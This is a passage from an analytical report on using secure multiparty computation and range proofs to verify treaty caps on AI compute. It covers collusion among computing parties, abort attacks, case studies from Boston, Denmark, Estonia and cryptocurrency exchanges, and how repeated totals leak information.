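| Computing parties | Liars survived with private channels only | Liars survived with broadcast or cryptography | Colluders that learn nothing if any party may stop the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
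| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Ben-Or and colleagues proved that parties can compute a plain sum and keep the inputs private even if all but one of them pool what they know. Adding hidden numbers leaves the degree of the curve that hides them unchanged, but multiplying them doubles it, so more parties are needed to recover the result. A group that publishes its total can therefore place less trust in the computing parties than a group that wants only a verdict on whether the total is within the limit, which requires multiplication.

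### Two blocs and a neutral party

Suppose two rival blocs of states share a cap on compute and appoint five computing parties, two from each bloc and one from a neutral country. Each state splits its compute figure into shares so that any three parties can reconstruct it. The scheme is therefore designed to tolerate collusion between two parties. But the two parties from one bloc answer to allied governments, so the other bloc has to assume that they already pool their shares. If the neutral party joins them, the three can read every figure. Each bloc's secrecy then depends on the neutral party, which the rival needs to bribe, hack or threaten successfully only once.

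The same three parties could also agree on a false result, because protocols designed for an honest majority lose all their security without one, as Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues point out in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*. A false total would fail the check against the states' commitments, but a verdict of only "within the cap" could not be checked this way unless the parties also produced a range proof together.

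The states could use five-of-five additive sharing instead, which keeps the figures secret even if any four parties collude. But any one party could then prevent the result by withholding its piece or losing it, for example in a server fire.

A better rule takes account of the blocs. A state with a figure of 40 splits it into 512, 300 and 247, which add up to 40 after wrapping at 1019. It gives 512 to both parties from bloc A and 300 to both from bloc B. It hides 247 in a curve, such as 247 + 600z + 85z², and gives each of the five parties one point on it, so that any three can reconstruct the curve.

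| Party | Bloc's piece | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 512 | 932 |
| A2 | 512 | 768 |
| B1 | 300 | 774 |
| B2 | 300 | 950 |
| Neutral | none | 277 |

A1, A2 and B1 compute 3 × 932 − 3 × 768 + 774 = 1266, which wraps to 247. Adding 512 and 300 gives 1059, which wraps to the figure, 40. A1, A2 and the neutral party can also find the 247, but they lack the 300, so the figure could still be anything. Of the ten possible groups of three, only the eight with a member from each bloc can reconstruct the figure.

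| Sharing rule | Who can read the figures | Who can block the result |
|---|---|---|
| Any three | Any three, including one bloc with the neutral party | Any three |
| All five | Only all five together | Any one |
| Any three, with both blocs represented | Any three that include both blocs | Either bloc, or any three |

Cryptographers have worked out the theory of rules like this. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* replaces the limit on how many parties might collude with a list of the groups that might, and generalises the limits of Ben-Or and colleagues to this case.

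The parties can add figures under the bloc rule as before. Comparing the total with the cap is harder, because the protocol has to stay secure even if either bloc colludes with the neutral party, which makes it resemble a computation between two players. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that, unless they use cryptography, two players who each hold one secret bit can't find out whether at least one of the bits is 1 without leaking extra information. The parties would therefore need a protocol built for a dishonest majority, which is slower but still fast enough for a single comparison. De Viti and colleagues note that such protocols can be more efficient when at least two parties are sure to be honest. That condition holds here, because if one bloc colludes with the neutral party, the two parties in the other bloc are still honest.

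### Secrecy or a guaranteed result

Under the bloc rule each bloc keeps a veto, and no cleverer sharing rule would remove it, because any group that can finish the computation without the other parties can also read the figures without them. With five parties, a rule that requires k of them hides the figures from k − 1 colluders and survives the loss of 5 − k parties, so protecting against one more colluder means tolerating the loss of one fewer party. Ishai and colleagues proved more generally that if s + t is at least the number of parties, no protocol that stores secrets can both hide them from t colluders and deliver a result when s parties misbehave.

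They also found a partial workaround for calculations that take each party's input once and return one answer. The parties first try a protocol that withstands any number of colluders. If someone stops it, they start again with a protocol that requires an honest majority. A cheating coalition of t parties then learns at most what it could learn from t + 1 runs of the calculation with inputs of its choice. Under a compute cap this would probably be harmless, because each declarant's input has to match a published commitment, so every run would give the same verdict.

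The escape works only if the declarants do the computing themselves. If an outside party quits, it takes its shares of everyone's figures, and the stricter limit applies again. If a declarant quits, it takes only its own figure, and the others can replace that with a default. Ishai and colleagues suggest zero, for example, but under a cap, zero would reward quitting. It would be better to use the declarant's full allowance, or a figure large enough to breach the cap.

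### Quitting when the answer is bad

A party that can stop the computation may be able to see the answer before deciding whether to quit. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin over a network if one of them may cheat. The cheating party follows the protocol up to some round, works out the result it would output if the other party quit, and uses that to decide whether to quit now or one round later. If honest parties always agree on the result, some strategy of this kind can bias it by at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of rounds. Adding rounds shrinks this minimum bias but never removes it. In a larger group, half the parties acting together can do the same.

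When the parties check a compute cap, the last one to reveal its share of the result has already seen the others' shares, so it learns the result first. If the result shows a breach by its own government or an ally, it can withhold its share and report a network fault.

Cohen and Lindell's *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* distinguishes a guaranteed result, which honest parties receive whatever the others do, from fairness, under which either everyone learns the answer or nobody does. Without an honest majority, neither is always possible. Fairness alone would help a verifier little, because a government that has overbuilt usually suspects what the verdict will be and can refuse to continue before anyone learns it.

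The treaty has to provide the remedy when a party stops the computation. Most protocols identify that party, according to *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010). In those cases, the treaty could set a deadline, allow one repeat, and then treat a refusal as grounds for inspecting the party's declared sites. Treating it as proof of a breach would go too far, because servers fail and a rival could knock one offline to frame its owner.

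If a government's computing party finishes eleven rounds without trouble and fails in the twelfth, the others will also suspect that it quit on purpose. To avoid this, a careful cheat would have to fail deliberately in a few earlier rounds, when it had nothing to hide.

### Three companies in one city

A sharing rule counts computing parties as separate if different organisations run them, but they can still share so much that one order or break-in reaches them all. A trial by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops the MPC software Sharemind, illustrates the problem. The team calculated a price index from shop scanner data, which retailers don't like to show competitors, and presented the prototype at a United Nations event in Dubai in October 2018.

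According to Cybernetica's *How to study price fluctuations in a privacy-preserving way*, the three computing parties ran on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud servers. With 3,843 rows of data, the calculation took seven and a half minutes in the faster of two set-ups and cost $31.50 in bandwidth. Doubling the data raised the time to 22 minutes and the cost to $165.

Three competing companies hosted the servers, but the servers were not fully independent. All three were in the Frankfurt region, two milliseconds apart, and ran the same software. Cybernetica's team wrote and deployed the program, so the same people presumably had administrator access to all three machines. A German court could have demanded data from every server. US authorities probably could have too, because all three companies are American and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets those authorities demand data that American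 providers store abroad.

None of this mattered for a speed test on test data supplied by New Zealand's statistics office, but it would matter for a compute cap. The short distances would also bring almost no benefit there, since the seven-round comparison described earlier would take about a hundredth of a second at Frankfurt's delays, compared with 0.7 seconds over a long-distance connection. States can therefore put the computing parties on different continents and under different legal systems without noticing the delay.

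A study of Estonian tax and education records came closer to real separation. Three organisations each hosted and administered their own part of the platform, and the developers had no control over the whole. *Students and Taxes* (2016) calls this both critical to the technology's acceptance and a key challenge.

The parties' software is harder to separate than their buildings. If all five parties install the same program, one hidden flaw or malicious update could send every share to the same place. The protocol's security proof would not rule this out, because it assumes that the program follows the protocol. The warhead prototype described earlier used an American and a Russian hash function side by side for a similar reason. Each bloc could write its own program from a public specification and compile it on its own machines. That would cost more and take longer to test, but a protocol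 for sums and one comparison is short enough to make it feasible.

A government can also lawfully order a host, such as a university or cloud company, to copy its shares and keep the order secret, and the host may have to comply.

In that case nobody else would notice, because pooling shares doesn't change any message. Tags and commitments expose a party that sends a false number, but not one that copies its files to an ally. The argument that reputation and lawsuits deter cheating fails here because it depends on some chance of getting caught. Hidden collusion might come to light only years later, through a defector or a leak.

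Between declaration rounds, hosts can limit the damage from gradual theft by adding a fresh random sharing of zero to the shares they hold. This leaves the hidden figures unchanged, but a thief can't combine shares stolen from one host before the refresh with shares stolen from another after it. The hosts must delete their old shares for this to work, and nobody can check that they have.

### Candidates and their motives

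Nobody can observe collusion, so the choice of parties has to rest on their motives. Estonia's proposed system for detecting VAT fraud relied on hosts with opposed interests. Fraud was costing the state an estimated 220 million euros a year in 2013, and companies resisted a law that would have made them hand over their invoices. *Role-Based Ecosystem for the Design, Development, and Deployment*, by Lapets, Dak Albab and colleagues, describes how companies would have split their declarations among three hosts: the tax board, a trade association representing the companies, and an IT centre under the justice ministry. The tax board wants to catch fraud and the association wants to protect its members, so neither has a reason to help the other read the data.

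The IT centre is a weaker choice. Including it made the calculation faster, because the best protocols and the software needed three hosts, but it also gave the state two of the three. Three-party protocols of this kind usually protect the inputs against only one curious host, so the two government bodies could have read the invoices by working together. The companies had to trust that rules on organisational independence would prevent this.

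The tax board never adopted the system. Processing 30 days of declarations would have taken about ten days instead of three, and the board would have had to show its risk-scoring rules to the other hosts. Neither objection applies to a compute cap, because the calculation is tiny and the rule is public.

**Rival governments** have the best motive not to collude with each other, but also a strong motive to quit. A declarant that runs a computing party under an all-must-agree rule doesn't need to trust anyone with its secret, because its privacy is "entirely in its own hands", as Ishai and colleagues put it. They also call this kind of security essentially useless in a system with many parties, since any of them can disrupt it. That risk might be acceptable with two or three governments, but probably not with thirty.

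**Neutral states** have less reason to quit, but a small country that depends on one bloc for trade or defence may find it hard to refuse a quiet request from that bloc. Under the bloc rule, a neutral state can't betray either side, whether it acts alone or with one bloc, so the parties can accept one that neither fully trusts. Its main job is to keep the system running if another server fails.

**International bodies** are slower to set up. The nearest precedent is JOCONDE, a project for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026. Cybernetica delivered a specification and a small prototype of a system that would let statistical offices compute joint results without exchanging data. Every organisation involved must explicitly approve each calculation, so in a treaty each party would have a veto. The design also uses trusted execution environments, sealed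 areas of a processor that are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. These would make it harder to copy shares unnoticed, if both blocs trusted the chips' manufacturer. European statistical offices share laws and a court to settle disputes, which rival blocs lack.

**Universities** have the expertise and little direct interest in the result, but they depend on governments for money and visas, and their servers are in some state's territory. A university could be a useful outside party in a scheme for firms within one country, where the law protects it. Between rival states, it would be safer to count each university as part of its own government's bloc.

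### When there are only two parties

If two governments share one cap and nobody else takes part, they can't rely on an honest majority, because a single cheater would be half the group. Publishing their total would also let each one work out the other's figure, so it makes sense to reveal only whether the total is within the cap.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) proved that two parties can fairly solve a class of problems that includes finding which of two numbers is larger. A cap check has this form, because two countries are in breach exactly when one country's figure is larger than the cap minus the other's figure. For two decades before this paper, cryptographers had generally taken Cleve's result to mean that two parties could compute nothing interesting fairly.

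Say country X has 40,000 H100-equivalents and country Y has 55,000, under a joint cap of 100,000. Counting in thousands, X's figure is 40 and Y leaves room for 45. After a preparatory step, the countries exchange shares in 100 rounds, arranged so that each learns the verdict in the round that matches its own number:

1. X learns in round 40 that the countries comply. Y will learn it in round 45.
2. If X quits in round 42, Y assumes that X's figure is 42. Since 42 fits into 45, Y reaches the same verdict that X has already seen.
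3. If X really had 50, the countries would be in breach, and Y would learn this in round 45, before X did. If Y then quit, X would take 45 as Y's room. Since 50 doesn't fit, X would also conclude that there was a breach.

Neither country gains by leaving after it has seen the answer. But X could still leave in round 10, before either knows anything. Y's fallback calculation would then use a figure of 10 and show no breach, so the countries would have to agree that an unfinished run doesn't count as a pass.

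The number of rounds grows with the range of possible figures. With two messages per round and a tenth of a second per message, 100 rounds take 20 seconds. Counting in single H100-equivalents would take 100,000 rounds, or about five and a half hours. That is far too slow for most uses of MPC, but not for a quarterly check. Counting in hundredths of an H100-equivalent would take 23 days.

Two governments could avoid a joint computation by dividing the shared cap into two national caps. Each would prove its own total with a range proof, and neither would need the other's cooperation to finish. They could no longer shift allowance between them without a new agreement, though rivals might not mind that.

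## What happened when these methods were used on real data?

No government or company is known to have tried these methods on compute figures. Boston employers, Danish farmers, Estonian officials and cryptocurrency exchanges have tried them on other confidential numbers. The Boston wage study, which has run for more than ten years, has the fullest record of what went wrong.

### Why Boston's employers kept their payrolls back

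The Boston Women's Workforce Council, formed in 2014 out of a mayoral task force on women at work, wanted to measure pay gaps from real payrolls because census figures rely on what people say they earn. More than 100 employers supported the plan, but it stalled for over a year because they worried that a leak could bring lawsuits over unequal pay or help a competitor. No outside body would hold the data either. The Council had enlisted a large local university to do the study, but it would not accept liability for a leak. The Council's director said they spent a year with experts in "fruitless pursuit" of a safe method, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*.

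Researchers at Boston University then proposed secure multiparty computation. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe three roles:

- Each employer enters its total pay by sex and job category on a web page that looks like a spreadsheet. Its browser adds a random number to every total.
- The university runs the server, which receives the masked totals and adds them up.
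- The Council holds the only key to the random numbers, which the browsers encrypt before sending. It adds them up and subtracts the result from the university's sum.

The Council and the university could have read every employer's figures by pooling what they held. Lapets and colleagues assumed that they wouldn't, because both wanted the study to succeed, the university depended on its reputation for integrity, and either would have faced legal claims if it had obtained the data. The study used only one body in the Council's role. If it had used several, employers would have needed only one of them to be honest.

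The researchers also wrote that nobody had to entrust the university with any data. This holds for the stored figures, but employers still had to trust the web page that the university's server sent to their browsers, because an altered page could have forwarded the pay totals before masking them. The researchers published their code for outsiders to inspect, though a payroll clerk had no easy way to tell whether the page ran that code. The browsers also used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were weak for the time. The US standards agency had stopped allowing keys of that length for government use after 2013. The server stored the masked totals and the encrypted random numbers together, so a thief who copied the database and later broke one key could have read every employer's pay data.

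An existing survey service based on Sharemind, the software used in the Estonian projects, would have divided trust among three hosts. The researchers turned it down partly because all three were outside the United States, and Boston's employers might not know what they could do if the hosts colluded, whereas they could sue a local university. Some employers still insisted on a non-disclosure agreement covering their masked figures, although these were meaningless without the random numbers. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable penalties would have protected employers better.

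### Two years of meetings

The project took two years to go from idea to first use, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The team spent much of that time explaining secret sharing to executives, personnel managers and lawyers, at a whiteboard or on conference calls. They spent the rest making the system usable for people who had little technical experience beyond spreadsheets.

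The standard software was unsuitable for those users. VIFF, a free framework for multiparty computation, would have required every employer to run a server that the others could reach, and many had strict firewalls and old machines. The simple protocol in which each participant adds its figure to a running total would have failed too, because everyone would have had to stay available for days or weeks and a single correction would have meant starting again. With the web page, each employer could submit at any time during a session of about two weeks. The remaining difficulties were ordinary ones, such as incompatible browsers, typing mistakes, support calls and scheduling.

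Himmelsbach and colleagues found that staff time cost more than computing or infrastructure. The university supplied its software engineers at a reduced rate, and upkeep has been cheap since. Each new session still has upfront costs because engineers must code any new questions before the session opens, and none can be added afterwards. Training workshops for employers also continue. Zakatov (2025), in *Architecture of Secure Multi-Party Computation as a Service*, calls existing multiparty technology too resource-intensive for wide adoption, but in Boston the main expense was explaining the system.

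A compute cap would have far fewer declarants, and so fewer meetings. But each government would probably want its own cryptographers to examine the design, and would not accept a rival's training course instead.

### Errors that nobody could see

A masked total looks random whether or not the employer typed it correctly, so the university's server could not detect that a company had entered its pay in cents instead of dollars. Lapets and colleagues warn that one malformed entry can destroy the value of the whole result. Their page therefore checks entries in the employer's own browser, where the real figures are still available, and highlights suspicious ones before masking them.

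An employer that discovers a mistake can resubmit its figures. The browser hashes the employer's email address, and the server uses the hash to find and overwrite the earlier entry. This only works if the employer notices the mistake in time. The Council can see how many employers have submitted but not what each one sent, so it can't spot a figure that looks wrong and contact the employer.

The same team ran into a different kind of error in March 2018, in a survey for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce. Nine large and mid-sized companies reported their spending with local minority-owned businesses. The software accepted numbers only up to 2^32 − 1 (about 4.3 billion), and one company's figure was larger. The engineers used a multiparty computation to rebuild everyone's shares with numbers that wrap at 2^40 instead of 2^32, without seeing any of the entries. Lapets and colleagues report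 that they learned only that one company's figure exceeded the old limit, a fact its public earnings reports would also have shown.

That repair worked because the company saw an error message and reported it. If the software had silently wrapped the figure around, the total would have been wrong by 4.3 billion. Negotiators would face the same problem if they set the range of a compute declaration too low, and fixing it would reveal that one declarant's figure had exceeded that range.

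### From 40 employers to 101

About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The 2017 round covered 114 employers with 166,705 employees, roughly 16 per cent of the Greater Boston workforce and the largest share among the rounds with published figures here. The 2021 data covered 156,000 employees, or 14 per cent of the workforce, according to Mantica's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. The 2025 data covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, or about 11 per cent, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

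Only about half of the more than 200 employers that have signed the Council's pledge sent data in 2025. The cryptography removed the original objection to taking part, but it did not give employers a reason to continue.

In the 2025 round, women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, up from 79 cents in 2023. Some of the change came from more women holding senior jobs. Men's performance pay also fell by 40 per cent, and the analysts could not say why. The employers taking part vary from round to round, and Mantica points out that the published averages don't follow individual companies. If a bank with very unequal pay had dropped out after 2023, the gap would have narrowed without anyone's pay changing, and the analysts could not have seen this in the hidden data. To rule this out, a compute regime would need every declarant in every round and a record of who had declared, even if the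 figures stayed sealed.

### When reporting became a legal duty

In July 2024 Massachusetts passed the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act, which requires employers with 100 or more workers to give the state a copy of their federal workforce form. For private employers this is the EEO-1, which counts employees by race, sex and job category. The state publishes only totals, and it chose Boston University and the Council to produce them.

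For the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025), the team received 3,014 EEO-1 forms covering more than 816,000 employees. For the office's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), employers sent in 2,294 submissions. The team extracted data from 1,962 forms, of which 1,526 covered Massachusetts organisations and represented 760,000 employees. The legal duty produced far more data than the voluntary pledge had, but the 2026 data still covered only about 37 per cent of the workforce at employers that file the form. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the state's upload page required no login and, in the first year, sent no confirmation that a form had arrived.

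The secrecy was also quite different from Boston's. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) describes the law as requiring companies to submit anonymised payroll data, but the two state reports describe readable PDF files, some handwritten, and note that the EEO-1 forms contained no pay data. The team kept the files on offline computers in a locked room and extracted the numbers with text-recognition software. It used multiparty computation only for the analysis that followed, so employers had to trust the team with their readable files. The team then added small random errors to the published totals.

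Because those people could read the forms, they could also correct errors. In 2026 they compared the extracted numbers with each form's row and column totals and fixed every discrepancy of more than 20 people. They estimate that the remaining errors affect at most 15,823 people, or about 2 per cent. Boston's system could not have produced such an estimate. Although the state report took almost no computing, four project leaders, four other staff and three students worked on the first one between January and April 2025.

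### A sugar auction and ten million tax records

The first large commercial use of multiparty computation took place in Denmark in January 2008. Danisco, the country's only sugar processor, bought beet from farmers under contracts that gave each farmer the right to deliver a certain amount. When the European Union cut its support for sugar, many farmers wanted to sell these rights and others wanted to buy them. The fairest way to trade them was a national auction with a single price.

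Each farmer had to state how much he would buy or sell at each of about 4,000 possible prices. These bids reveal a lot about how profitable a farm is, and farmers feared that Danisco would use them when negotiating their next contracts. Danisco did not want the growers' association to run the auction alone, and hiring a consultancy would have been expensive. So Danisco, the association and a research project each ran one of three servers. The farmers' computers split the bids into encrypted shares, so no single server could read the bids.

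About 1,200 farmers took part, and rights to about 25,000 tonnes of beet were traded. The computation took about half an hour on the computers of the time. The servers could find the price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, which takes about twelve comparisons of total supply with total demand. Checking a compute cap takes one comparison.

The Estonian study, whose three separate hosts were described in the previous section, used much more data. In 2015 a research centre wanted to know whether students who worked during their degrees were more likely to graduate late. It needed to link about ten million income-tax records from the tax board with half a million records from the education ministry, but tax secrecy was an obstacle. Estonia's data protection authority accepted that the hosts would not be processing personal data, because none of them could read it, so the study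 did not need a special permit. Linking and analysing the records took days of computing.

A recent American project shows that it is still hard to keep servers under separate control. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion*, Buxbaum, Tassis and colleagues collected the browsing habits of 7,926 paid volunteers around the 2024 presidential election and used them to estimate support for the candidates. They split the data among three servers and trained the model in about 70 minutes. But the software they chose worked only if a single Amazon account could reach all three servers. The team put the servers in one account and locked its own operators out, so that the servers could run only programs that all the operators had agreed on.

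| | Contributors | Who computed | Data | Computing time | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2008 | About 1,200 farmers | Danisco, growers' association, research project | Bids at about 4,000 prices | About 30 minutes | Auction rules agreed by buyer and growers |
| Estonia, 2015 | Tax board and education ministry | Three separate hosts | About 10.5 million records | Days | Ruling that the hosts processed no personal data |
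| Boston, 2017 | 114 employers | University and Council | Pay totals for 166,705 employees | Negligible | Voluntary pledge |
| United States, 2024–25 | 7,926 volunteers | Three servers in one cloud account | Visits to 517 websites | About 70 minutes per training run | Consent and ethics approval |

The Danish and Estonian organisers needed only a price and some statistics, which everyone was willing to publish. Their participants also had no strong reason to lie. For example, a farmer who bid falsely risked buying or selling at a price he disliked. Cryptocurrency exchanges, by contrast, have published sums that they had a strong reason to falsify.

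### Proving that an exchange can pay its customers

A cryptocurrency exchange holds coins for its customers, and it is solvent if it has at least as many coins as it owes. The public blockchain shows how many coins are at each address, and the exchange can show that it controls an address by signing a message with the address's key. The amount it owes each customer is private, so a proof of solvency has to show that a hidden sum is no larger than a public figure. A check on a compute cap has to show the same thing, with the cap in place of the reserves.

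Around the time the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, the Bitcoin developers Gregory Maxwell and Peter Todd proposed a sum tree for this purpose. It resembles the Merkle tree that sealed the warhead passports, except that each node also includes the total of the balances below it. Suppose three customers hold 12, 5 and 8 coins. The exchange hashes each balance with the customer's identity, combines the entries in pairs, adding the balances at each step, and publishes the top node, which shows 25. Each customer receives the few neighbouring nodes needed to recompute the path from his balance to the top. If his balance is missing or too low, he can't reproduce the published top node.

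An exchange with only 15 coins could add a fake customer with a balance of −10:

- It pairs the fake customer with the one who holds 12, which gives a node of 2.
- It pairs the customers who hold 5 and 8, which gives a node of 13.
- The top node now shows 15, and the exchange appears solvent.

The customers with 5 and 8 coins see a neighbouring total of 2 and find nothing wrong. Only the customer with 12 coins sees the −10. The exchange would therefore place the fake entry beside an account whose owner never checks.

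Negative balances lower a sum tree's total in ordinary arithmetic, just as the wraparound cheat does in modular arithmetic. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about 8 billion dollars of its customers' money missing. Its co-founder Gary Wang later testified that its software let Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by the same people, run a negative balance with a credit line of 65 billion dollars. FTX never published a sum tree, but if it had published one without range proofs, Alameda's debt would have reduced the total that FTX appeared to owe its other customers.

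The original tree also had a subtler flaw, which researchers published several years later. Each node's hash covered the sum of the two balances below it but not each balance separately. For the customers with 5 and 8 coins, an exchange could therefore claim a total of 8 instead of 13. It would tell the first customer that his neighbour had 3 coins and the second that his neighbour had none. Both sums come to 8, so both customers' checks would pass. Including each balance separately in the hash fixes this.

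Customers can learn something about their neighbours' balances even from an honestly built sum tree. Later designs therefore hide the balances in commitments and attach range proofs. The exchange with two million customers, mentioned earlier, used such a design. After FTX failed, several large exchanges began publishing trees, and in February 2023 Binance added a zero-knowledge proof that no customer's balance was negative.

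The total is reliably complete only if customers check that their accounts are included. If one customer in twenty checks, an exchange that leaves out 100 accounts at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of going unnoticed. If it leaves out one large account whose owner has died, the omission will almost certainly go unnoticed.

Customers also can't check what isn't in the tree. An exchange may owe billions to lenders who aren't customers, or borrow coins for the day of the snapshot and return them the next morning. The arithmetic in a proof-of-reserve report could therefore be correct while the exchange was insolvent. Mazars, an accounting firm that had reviewed reserves for several exchanges, stopped doing so in December 2022, and a few months later the US audit regulator warned investors that these reports were not audits.

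### What carries over to a compute cap

The speed achieved in these uses carries over to checking limits on AI compute. So does the lesson that organisations will take part if nobody else has to hold their raw figures, at least when they have little to lose. Most of the other conditions were easier than they would be between rival governments.

Errors mattered little in Boston. If one of the 114 employers had misplaced a column, the pay gap might have been out by a cent or two, and the next round would have replaced it. Under a joint compute cap, a firm that entered 250,000 H100-equivalents instead of 25,000 would push the result over the cap, and the other declarants would not know whom to suspect. A country that proves its own total is better placed to catch such mistakes, because it knows all its figures and can add them up before it publishes anything. This is an argument for dividing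 a shared cap into separate national ones. Where that isn't possible, each declarant should at least commit to its figures, which Boston's employers could not do, so that it can later open a disputed entry.

Missing participants did not matter much for these workforce statistics either. The Council could publish a useful pay gap from 11 per cent of the workforce, and Massachusetts could publish figures on who holds which jobs from 37 per cent. But a joint compute total that leaves out a single firm with 25,000 H100-equivalents can't be used to show that a group is under its cap.

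Boston's employers were mostly cooperative and gained nothing by sending false figures, so the designers could assume that everyone followed the protocol. Cryptocurrency exchanges are more like a country near its compute cap, because they profit from understating what they owe customers. But each customer has a motive to check that the exchange counted his coins, whereas nobody has a similar motive to check each chip in a country's data centres. A chipmaker could compare its sales records with the country's declaration, but it may not know where its chips are now, and its government is likely to be a party to the agreement.

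No state intelligence service is known to have attacked the Boston, Danish or Estonian systems. This is weak evidence that they would have withstood an attack, because pay data and beet prices were hardly worth the effort and the theft of shares can leave no trace. State attackers have targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, but they went after the coins and not the proofs. In February 2025 thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Without breaking any cryptography, they altered the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so that the staff saw a routine payment while signing a different one. Boston's employers also typed their figures into a web page sent by someone else's server. A government that declares its chips should run a program built by its own engineers, on a machine that loads nothing from the other side.

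## What do repeated totals give away?

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argues for using these methods to check an AI treaty between the United States and China. Each government would run an agreed program on its own data, and the other "sees only the results of the computation". But the results themselves reveal information, and a regime with regular declaration rounds produces a new result each round.

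*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proves that a participant learns only the sum of the others' figures from one joint total, provided nobody colludes or cheats. The paper proposes that banks add up their risks using the cancelling masks described earlier, so that regulators can see a whole industry's exposure without seeing any one bank's. With three banks, the first can remove the masks it exchanged with the other two, which leaves it with the second bank's figure plus a random number and the third bank's figure minus the same number. Adding the two gives the other banks' joint figure, which the first bank could have found anyway by subtracting its own figure from the total.

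Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the method on public records of property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo for every quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. Their conclusion that nobody can work back from such totals to the individual banks is true of a single total and a reader with no other information, but their example has 99 totals. Bank of America and Wells Fargo each merged with another large bank in the autumn of 1998, and the data switch to the merged companies in successive quarters. A reader with only the joint totals would probably have seen two jumps, and the newspapers would have explained which merger caused each one.

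### Two totals and a new building

Suppose a country publishes a total of 75,000 H100-equivalents in one declaration round and 95,000 in the next, and satellite pictures show that one new site has started up and nothing else has changed. A rival can subtract the first total from the second and learn that the new site holds 20,000, even though the commitments and proofs all worked as designed.

If the country had built its four sites one at a time and declared its total after each, the totals would have been 40, 65, 75 and 95 thousand. A rival could have worked out each site's figure by subtracting the previous total.

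Statisticians call this a differencing attack. It also works against a hospital that answers questions only about large groups of patients. Someone can ask how many patients carry a certain gene, then how many patients other than Mr X carry it. Encrypting the records doesn't prevent this, because the correct answers together reveal whether Mr X carries the gene.

The attack gets weaker when several sites change at once. If the other three sites might together have gained or lost up to 2,000, the attacker can only conclude that the new site holds between 18,000 and 22,000. In a country where dozens of sites grow every quarter, a change in the national total reveals little about any one of them, but firms and small countries are more exposed.

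### Subtracting one's own figure

Any two of the three firms in the earlier example can also learn the third's figure by subtracting their own figures from the joint total. They don't need to run the computation or pool any shares to do this, so the safeguards against collusion among computing parties can't prevent it.

A single firm can sometimes do nearly as well. If the holdings are 80, 10 and 5, the firm with 10 can subtract its own holding from the total of 95 and learn that the largest firm has at most 85, which is about 6 per cent above the true figure.

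Statistical offices have dealt with this for decades. The US Census Bureau gives the example of a state with two fruit stores. If the Bureau published their combined sales, each owner could calculate the other's exactly, so it must withhold the figure. Some offices require at least three contributors and also withhold a total if one contributor accounts for 60 per cent or more of it. The 80, 10 and 5 would fail the 60 per cent test. The total for two governments sharing a cap would fail the three-contributor test.

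A statistical office can leave one cell of a table blank and publish the rest, but the parties to a compute cap can't withhold the total this way because it is the only figure the regime produces. They can instead publish whether the total is within the cap.

### What outsiders already know

Rivals don't start from nothing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate the compute at a site from mostly public sources:

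1. They find the site through news, company announcements and satellite pictures.
2. They count the cooling units outside the buildings and the fans on each unit, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives an estimate of the power that the computers draw.
3. They infer the type of chip from records of which company owns which chips.
4. They divide the power by what one such chip needs, including its share of the server and the building's other equipment.

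An estimate based on seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha came to 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made large errors, such as estimating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, after mistaking the type of cooling. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

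Outsiders can often tell when a site starts up. Epoch AI judged from a picture taken on 18 August 2026 that Building 5 of Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia was running, partly because some cooling fans had left coloured motion traces in the image. Building 6 was still under construction.

Chip shipments are another source, although sales figures are often incomplete. The Decoder notes that Epoch AI's sales database relies on financial reports and analyst estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as independent evidence, because lists compiled from permits and news vary in accuracy.

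A published total improves all these estimates. Power contracts might show that the example country's four sites draw 80, 50, 40 and 20 megawatts. To estimate each site's compute from its power, a rival needs to know how much compute a megawatt supports, which varies a lot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. If the rival knows only that the country's rate lies between these two, its estimates are rough. If the country publishes its total of 95,000, the rival can divide that total among the sites in proportion to their power.

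| Site | Power | Estimate from power alone | Estimate from power and the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 MW | 38,000 to 67,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 50 MW | 24,000 to 42,000 | 25,000 |
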